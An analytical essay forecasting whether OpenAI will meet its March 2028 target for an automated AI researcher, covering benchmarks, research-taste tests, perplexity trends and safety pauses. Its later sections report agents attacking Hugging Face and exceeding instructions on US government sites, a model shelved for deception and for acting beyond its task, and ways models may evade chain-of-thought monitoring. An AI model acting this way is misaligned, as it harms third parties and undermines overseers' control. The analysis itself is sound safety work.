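OpenAI may have met its date mainly because AI improved quickly everywhere. The mathematical results are good evidence for this. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, as Williams notes. OpenAI's result had come only about ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's models also match or beat OpenAI's on Epoch AI's tests of realistic research work. Anthropic estimates that its models were leading about a quarter of its research and development in August.

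If Anthropic could have announced a research intern at about the same time, we learn little about OpenAI in particular from the kept deadline. A phone maker that promises a better camera next year will probably deliver one, and so will all its competitors, because they buy sensors from the same few suppliers. AI companies don't depend on shared suppliers in quite this way, but they hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar chips and learn from one another's releases.

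Pachocki still deserves some credit for predicting how fast the industry would move, if he had a few days' work in mind from the start. But if OpenAI met the first deadline because of general progress in the industry, its chance of meeting the second depends less on how well it plans than on whether that progress continues. Measurements of many companies' models are a better guide to that than one company's announcement.

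### Ten months and 29 months

OpenAI announced both dates in October 2025, when September 2026 was ten or eleven months away and March 2028 was 29 months away. Short forecasts are usually easier, and Altman explained why in this case. When a viewer asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, he said that the company typically develops many separate pieces, each a "hard-won" victory, and can predict "fairly well" what it will have once it puts them together. It already had a lot of those pieces, he said.

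Meeting the intern deadline is evidence that OpenAI can forecast one kind of progress, the assembly of parts it already has. An automated researcher probably needs pieces that nobody had in October 2025, such as much better judgment about which experiments are worth running. A team can't schedule a discovery like that with the same confidence, because it may come next month or the field may spend three years on ideas that don't work.

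The length of the plan alone makes a large difference, even if every stage is equally hard. Suppose, again only for illustration, that OpenAI has an 80% chance of completing any ten months of its research plan on time. A 29-month plan contains 2.9 such periods, so the chance of finishing it on time is 0.8^2.9, or about 52%. Once the first ten months have gone to plan, 1.9 periods remain and the chance rises to about 65%. A kept deadline should therefore raise confidence in the later one a little, even if you learn nothing new about OpenAI's planning, because the company has finished part of the work on schedule. If the later stages are harder than the first, both figures are too high.

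OpenAI's record fits this pattern only loosely. Its longest forecast, the four-year alignment goal, is going worst, but it also missed its shortest, the December date for adult mode.

### The case for giving OpenAI more credit

Few companies would have announced the intern goal. OpenAI's leaders publicly named a month for something that had never existed, and admitted that they might miss it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have already built the intern when it announced the goal. Pachocki told viewers that the company hadn't been withholding anything "extremely crazy", and Altman denied that it was hiding a giant secret. Over the winter, most informed outsiders would have predicted that public models would not reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the deadline. More than three weeks before the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded.

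OpenAI's other dates give this case some support. The company let its date for adult mode fail publicly, so it doesn't claim success on every date. Its forecast about discoveries, which outsiders could check, was too cautious. Someone persuaded by this evidence might start with 50% confidence in OpenAI's planning instead of 30%, and give an unreliable planner a 40% chance of declaring success instead of 60%. The announcement would then raise their confidence to about 70%.

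That position is defensible, but parts of the argument are weaker than they first appear. Outsiders doubted that AI would reach a measured time horizon. Few of them would have bet against OpenAI announcing that it had an intern, which is much easier to do. Their doubts therefore show how surprising the pace of AI was, and METR's measurements and the mathematical proofs had already established that, or soon would, without OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also could not have disguised the failure of adult mode. Its warnings that it might fail were candid, but they also made failure less damaging to it.

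The argument about specificity is the strongest. OpenAI named a month when it could have said "in the next few years", as Altman did in the same livestream about its planned devices. An unreliable planner's chance of meeting the deadline may therefore be somewhat lower than 60%, and someone who started with 30% confidence in OpenAI's planning could reasonably finish at 45% or even 50%. Only someone who already trusted OpenAI's planning before September could finish much higher.

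## What the March 2028 target requires and how fast AI is approaching it

How close OpenAI is to its March 2028 target depends on which version you use, because the wording has changed several times since October 2025. In March 2026, Heaven reported plans for a fully automated system of many agents that would work on problems too large for people. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they expected AI to do a share of the company's research. In September, OpenAI was aiming for an AI researcher that works under supervision.

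| Date | What OpenAI expects by March 2028 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | Set the high-level goals |
| March 2026 | A fully automated research system made of many agents | Stay in charge and set the goals |
| June 2026 | "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" | Work "in tandem" with the systems |
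| September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher" | Supervise it |

The June version is by far the easiest to meet. In it, Altman and Pachocki also gave no deadline for building a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate" research, and mentioned March 2028 only when describing what they believed might have happened by then. If OpenAI used Anthropic's counting method and got a figure close to Anthropic's 26%, it could say it had met the June version more than a year early.

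In September OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for its AI researcher. It wrote that the intern works under human "direction" and the researcher under human "supervision", which presumably means less involvement. Requiring supervision isn't clearly a retreat from the earlier target, since Pachocki had always expected people to set the goals. But OpenAI didn't say how much supervision it had in mind, which could range from reading a monthly report to correcting the system every afternoon.

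The target has therefore become easier to declare met, perhaps for good reasons. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that deciding what is worth doing would be a key long-term role for people. A company that believes this shouldn't promise an AI researcher that works without people, but it could still say how much of the work the AI must do alone.

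### What separates a researcher from an intern

Kahn took the 2028 goal to mean a system that could set its own research questions. That goes a little beyond OpenAI's wording, but a system that needed people to supply every question would be hard to tell apart from a very good intern. In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki gave "Go improve model capability" as an example of an instruction that no system could follow in 2026. A reasonable reading of the target is a system that can follow such an instruction, choosing its own research questions within a broad aim set by people.

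Suppose OpenAI wants to make pretraining cheaper. An intern can test whether a particular mix of data helps. A researcher has to list perhaps twenty ideas, drop most of them after small experiments, decide which of the rest to run on thousands of GPUs, and notice when the most promising result comes from a bug. Most of these decisions come before anyone knows the right answer, and a bad one can waste a month.

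Pachocki thought long tasks and tasks with no clear score were difficult for the same reason. If you have a year to solve a precisely stated mathematical problem, you know what counts as success but not what to do on the first day. He therefore saw teaching models to evaluate partial progress as a central research challenge. He was optimistic, partly because pretraining already gives models some idea of what good unfinished work looks like.

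An automated researcher would also need less steering. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. At one intervention for every two tasks of about six hours, a project that would take a person 15 weeks would need about 50 interventions. That is three or four per week of human work, not vastly more than a doctoral student might want. But a good student usually knows when to ask for help, while an agent that has gone wrong may carry on as if nothing were wrong, so somebody has to watch it.

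### Extrapolating the time horizon to March 2028

On working for weeks at a time, the best-known measurements point to fast progress. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. March 2028 was then about 16 months away. If the pace holds:

27 × 2^(16/3.6) ≈ 590 hours

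That is about 15 working weeks of 40 hours. In the longer record that METR published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace the result is much smaller:

27 × 2^(16/7) ≈ 130 hours

Either figure would be much longer than a few days. Only the faster pace would reach the length of something like a whole research project, and even then a six-month project (about 1,040 hours) would be out of reach until roughly the end of June 2028.

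The 27-hour starting point depends on METR's estimates of how long people take on each task, which often rest on few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the starting point between 12 and 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which corresponds to a range of about 440 to 830 hours in March 2028. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people attempted METR's harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be different.

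It is harder to know whether each doubling of task length represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which supports extrapolating from recent models. But few of the tasks in METR's January set would take a person a full working day or longer. Extrapolating from 27 hours to 590 assumes that the pattern continues at lengths where nobody has measured it.

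A 50% success rate is also less useful in research than in a test. If a program can check the answers, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful. Three copies whose failures are independent have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of producing at least one right answer, and the program can identify it. But if three agents propose different research directions, choosing between them takes judgement or months of experiments.

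The tasks in such a test also come with the question already chosen, so a horizon of 590 hours does not show that a model can judge which problems are worth that much work. Reinforcement learning, the training that has improved models most quickly, has the same limitation. It works best where a program can score the attempts, and it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

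METR tested models on some tasks of this kind. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is its own staff's job, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's researchers may be demanding judges of work in their own specialty, but designing an evaluation is close to what an automated AI researcher would have to do.

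### A slower trend inside OpenAI

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's benchmark badly overstate what agents can do in real research. He compared estimated METR horizons at 80% success with horizons he derived from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's. His central estimate of the OpenAI horizon is about 12 minutes, and he found that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

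A rough calculation from the unaided success rates that OpenAI published in November supports part of his case. It assumes, as METR's method does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. It also takes the middle of OpenAI's two bands, two to four hours and four to eight hours, as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the odds were 0.46/0.54 in the shorter band and 0.35/0.65 in the longer one, so they fell by a factor of 0.63 per doubling. These figures are enough to estimate the task length at any success rate.

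| Success rate without help | Length in March 2026 | Length in October 2026 | Doubling time | March 2028 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months | 130 hours |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 23 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | half an hour |

The projections in the table depend heavily on the reliability required. If one success in three is enough, the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete has been growing almost as fast as METR's trend. At 50% reliability, they would complete tasks of about three working days by March 2028, the length in OpenAI's definition of an intern, although they would be working without help. At 80%, they have hardly improved. The 80% row is the least certain because it lies well outside the task lengths OpenAI reported, but it agrees with Naam.

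METR's figure could still be right. METR gives its models self-contained tasks, while an agent at OpenAI may fail because the request was vague, the cluster was down or the idea could never have worked. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible as stated, no model can reach 80%. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work as the agents improved, and a task the agent would have completed unaided counts as a failure if the researcher made even a quick correction they could have skipped. Naam's comparison therefore probably understates the agents' ability, but it is still the right measure of whether OpenAI can let agents do its research unsupervised.

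### Testing judgement separately from coding

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research taste, which is part of what the time horizon leaves out. They define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test supplies the problem, so it covers only designing experiments and interpreting results.

In each of eight tasks, the model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words but can't write the code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, codes the experiment, runs it on a single H100 (a GPU widely used in data centres) and reports back. The researcher decides what the result means and what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Because every researcher has the same coder, a model can't do well just by programming better. The tasks include choosing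 training data, pretraining language models and making models resist adversarial prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then had them work under the same limits with the same coder. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

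Claude Opus 5.5 used GPU time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of several experts, so it could match a result that took that expert 40 hours of GPU time in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage may be small, but the best of several experts is harder to beat than a typical one. Running the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as employing the experts.

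Efficiency at the frontier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored GPU time and compared final results with the expert's, they found no acceleration. That measure had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and at that rate would only roughly double again by March 2028. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but their best answers have improved at the old pace. The speed is extremely valuable to a company short of chips, but a researcher whose job is to find something new also needs better answers.

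The tasks also suit AI. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and numerical scores, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may wait weeks to learn whether an idea still helps in a large model. TasteVal is good evidence that models can run a sensible series of experiments once somebody has chosen the problem, which is more than most people would expect of an intern. It provides little evidence about whether they can choose the problem themselves, and the other evidence on that is less favorable. For example, a tiny share of OpenAI's agent output goes into planning, and models had trouble picking out key findings when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

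### Better predictions of OpenAI's code

OpenAI has also published data on the models underneath its agents. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and log-perplexity measures how badly it does on text it hasn't seen. For N tokens it is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a lower value of the measure means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this measure is key to understanding progress because other training methods mostly use intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

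The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. If OpenAI calculated these scores per token with natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 48% with the unreleased model.

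In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

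Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, the figure would fall from 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months, well before March 2028. At the older pace, it would take about a year and a half to two and a half years and miss the date. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happens, AI could be transforming the most expensive part of OpenAI's research before its automated researcher is due.

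The steep part of the trend, though, covers less than a year and probably only a handful of models. The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics was also noticed only afterwards, and it doesn't establish what loss a model needs to judge a research plan. The measure also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning before it answers, since chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in written steps) doesn't reduce perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right. It is evidence that the basic abilities an AI researcher would need are improving quickly, but it doesn't show how much more improvement OpenAI needs.

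### Forecasts from the autumn of 2026

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in November, and the largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators had unusual access to internal data. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

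The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. This standard is at least as demanding as anything OpenAI has promised, so by their forecast the March 2028 target is cautious.

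METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. They then projected forward in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
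|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

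Several of the methods use the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR's estimate is too high, they will all be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, still gave even odds that such a researcher would exist before 2029. The forecast has moved a long way in three months, and another surprise could move it a long way back.

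Predictions that somebody will have an automated researcher don't necessarily apply to OpenAI. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic may be well ahead. But METR (2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought even that model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, although it called the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks.

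Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast about AI, also changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. That means by about late 2028, slightly after OpenAI's date, though OpenAI's AI researcher doesn't need to match the best humans. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Mathematical proofs can be checked, however, so the comparison with mathematics leaves out much of the judgement that research requires.

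The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take much longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, his median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation covers far more than AI research, so the 2040 date isn't a forecast for OpenAI's target. But his 20% estimate is much lower than the AI Futures Project's view would suggest. In earlier essays, Erdil had argued that progress depends on experiments and computing power as well as thinking, so many automated researchers would speed it up less than people imagine.

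### Whether the slowest parts of research will set the pace

OpenAI gave a similar warning in September, when it wrote that the least automatable tasks, and perhaps computing power, would come to hold research back. If agents can speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, research as a whole goes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If agents do 90% of the work (p) 10 times as fast (s), research goes about 5.3 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the overall speedup only to 10 times, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. If that tenth is deciding which questions matter, it is also the work that most distinguishes a researcher from an intern.

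The number of chips also limits progress. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an hour, but OpenAI can't do a hundred large training runs at once, and an experiment that needs three weeks on a cluster still takes three weeks if an agent designed it. If the number of chips stays the same, extra labour usually produces a less than proportional gain. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that speeding up progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

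METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, according to Mowshowitz, found none that would prevent further acceleration and no strong diminishing returns. Better judgement can also make up for a shortage of chips. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, in TasteVal's sense, gets as much from one hour on a GPU as the expert would from 2.3 hours. The share p can change too, because each new model can do some tasks that its predecessor couldn't, so work that limits progress this year may be automated next year.

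Better models help with AI research before they can do it alone. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which was unusually easy to score. Still, if a new model helps people build its successor faster, progress can accelerate without anyone automating the whole job.

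These replies work well against the claim that bottlenecks have already stopped acceleration, but less well against the claim that bottlenecks will stop it later. Suppose agents can help with 75% of the work and currently make that part three times as fast. Research then goes 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2 times as fast, which is about what METR estimated. But it could never go more than four times as fast unless agents also learned to do the remaining 25%. Doubling the agents' speed would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to about 2.7 times. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is in this position.

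The main risk to OpenAI's March 2028 date is a bottleneck in the research needed to build an automated researcher, such as finding a way to train judgement that no program can score. A chip shortage once the system exists matters less, because a system that could plan and finish a three-month project would meet the target even if it spent half its time waiting for a free cluster.

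## Safety pauses and proposed limits that could delay the target

OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target even if it solves every technical problem in building an automated researcher, because it might choose to slow down or a government might require it to. Missing the date for that reason would be weak evidence about how well OpenAI forecasts technical progress. Such a delay is realistic, since OpenAI halted training of its latest models twice between July and September 2026 and said after the second halt that it expected to do so again.

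### Research restrictions in July and August 2026

The first halt followed a security incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated environments where a model can run code, and much of the reinforcement learning (RL) for coding agents consists of writing programs and testing them. OpenAI restored the service with significant new restrictions, but the computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

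OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned RL run was still on hold then.

A second set of limits was in force by then. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company confined Astra to more secure research environments and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements.

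None of this made OpenAI miss its first deadline. It released Astra 27 days after restricting it, and announced its intern three days later. A two-week stop is about 2% of the time between 20 July 2026 and the end of March 2028. Repeated stops would matter more. If OpenAI paused for two weeks every quarter from September 2026, it would lose 12 weeks before the March 2028 target, assuming no useful work continued during the pauses.

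Monitoring would have a smaller but lasting effect. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If the requirement covered all of OpenAI's work, which it doesn't, and the number of chips stayed fixed, 20 of every 120 GPU-hours would go to monitoring, leaving a sixth less for research. A company that doubled its computing power every year would make up that loss in about three months.

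### Where the GPUs went

OpenAI reported that in the week after the August limits, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the RL workloads it analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These figures are enough to work out how large a share Astra had. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others, then:

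0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models' share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter before the limits to about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers had moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which matched what the researchers were telling colleagues.

A limit on one model mostly moves research elsewhere, but it can still slow progress, because researchers presumably had a reason for using Astra. OpenAI had to move about 15% of the GPUs off Astra. It lost about 2% of this research computing if the reassigned GPUs were as useful in their new work, and about 15% if they were useless there. The loss could be even larger if an hour of work on the best model is worth much more than an hour on an older one.

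I wouldn't rely too heavily on one week of data. Most of the Astra computing in the preceding two and a half weeks went into testing the new safety and security measures, so the 59.2% fall started from an already abnormal level. The July shutdown also had a very different effect. It disrupted a service that training in general depended on, so the work had fewer places to go and total RL computing dropped.

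A future restriction could delay the automated researcher even if OpenAI kept its chips in use. The researcher will probably need the strongest model available. If the restriction covers that model, improving older ones would be a poor substitute.

### A target that would trigger OpenAI's own rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. For AI self-improvement, that threshold is the full automation of AI research, which is very close to what Pachocki announced for March 2028. If OpenAI builds the system he described, its own policy will require safeguards before the work can safely continue, as it did with Astra.

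OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities on the evening of 6 August and announced the restrictions the next day. It has had a target date for an automated researcher since October 2025, so it could have the safeguards ready in time. The softer versions of the goal, from June and September 2026, might also stay below the threshold.

OpenAI's leaders, who set the date, would largely make the decision. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

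### Pachocki's case for slowing down

On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay about why the company might have to slow down. He wrote that he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, but that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

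His main worry was that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking what its models are doing. OpenAI monitors the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It tries to reward only the outcome of the reasoning and not the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI does have to supervise.
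- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning at all.

Better pretraining is some of the best evidence that OpenAI is approaching an automated researcher, but it also makes the resulting models harder to monitor. Faster technical progress therefore makes a safety delay to the March 2028 target more likely. Pachocki hoped that monitors with access to a model's internal activity would help, but he expected general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

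He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he thought broader measures were needed.

The strongest reason Pachocki saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI systems. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to use the best ones to secure important infrastructure. Kahn called this circular, because the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. That is a bit too harsh, since it makes sense to want good defences first if other people will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But the argument is weaker if the leading companies all slow down together,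 and it supports only systems that are aligned well enough to trust as defenders. Pachocki also warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

He also said that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but that he didn't think greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole. A company under that competitive pressure may keep going while sincerely wishing that everyone would stop. The essay is therefore better evidence that OpenAI would join a shared slowdown than that it would accept a long one alone.

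### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again less than three weeks later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while using US government websites, and that it halted training of its latest models within hours. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

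Three days after that, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, blamed the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the model was meant to be much better than its predecessor, especially at working without human help.

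An intern has to get better at working without help to become a researcher. If models became less trustworthy as they became more independent, that would be a serious problem for the March 2028 goal, though one model is too little evidence of such a trend. OpenAI could in principle use a model for research without releasing it, but by September it also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. A model that failed badly enough might therefore never become a research assistant.

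The delay to OpenAI's products was short in any case. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### Limits that other people could impose

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed binding every leading lab to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't name a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules.

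Whether the first limit affects the March 2028 target could depend on where it is set. An automated researcher about as good as a competent person may not count as superintelligence. But a limit in the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities could take effect within months if the recent trend in perplexity continues. Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which Pachocki says is getting harder.

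They also wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". An agreement would reduce that disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. This would make a delay to OpenAI's target more likely and easier for the company to accept.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If OpenAI produced such a model about every six months, it would face two or three waits between December 2026 and March 2028, or 120 to 270 days in all. The actual delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working and some of the waiting would overlap with testing. But the rule would apply directly to the step that matters for automated research, when a new model starts helping to build its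 successor.

Congress is unlikely to stop OpenAI before its March 2028 target. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would let the US government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but OpenAI could use an automated researcher internally without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after the target.

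President Trump is also an obstacle. He told reporters in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. He had agreed with China's president that week to share information about AI dangers, but not to slow AI development. OpenAI itself wants mandatory federal rules. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety requirements should take priority if the company can't meet them without slowing capability growth. For now, a delay that OpenAI chooses, alone or with other labs, looks more likely than one that a government imposes.

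### The date since September

OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly changed the March 2028 date since its 6 September announcement, or to have repeated it after the second pause. Three days after the announcement, Lehane described the same aim without giving a date.

OpenAI has attached conditions to the plan. When Altman and Pachocki gave the dates in October 2025, they said they might fail, but not that they might choose to stop. In the September announcement, OpenAI promised to slow or halt development of any system it can't adequately safeguard. It also wrote that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement at all must depend on human control and on informed democratic choices. The target now means something like "by March 2028, if we still think it is safe". That is a better policy than an unconditional date, but outsiders will find it harder to judge.

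### Scoring a goal that OpenAI may choose to miss

Suppose OpenAI pauses the relevant work for a total of six months and has an automated researcher in August 2028. It would miss its March 2028 target by five months, but would meet it if the deadline were extended by the length of the pause.

| Rule | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the calendar | Missed | Counts a justified pause as a forecasting error |
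| Cancel the goal if OpenAI pauses for safety | No result | Lets OpenAI decide whether the goal counts |
| Extend the deadline by the length of the pause | Met | Assumes that research stopped during the pause |

Judging OpenAI strictly by the calendar, with no allowance for safety pauses, is right for anyone who mainly wants to know when automated research will arrive. A regulator preparing for it, for example, doesn't much care why it is late. But this rule is an unfair test of forecasting, and it gives OpenAI a reason to skip a pause that would make it miss the date.

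Cancelling the goal after a pause creates the opposite temptation, to pause projects that are already late. If OpenAI had four goals, two on schedule and two behind, and paused one of the late ones for safety reasons, its record would become two successes out of three instead of two out of four. This could happen without any dishonesty, because OpenAI has less to lose by pausing a late project and so will agree to a pause more easily.

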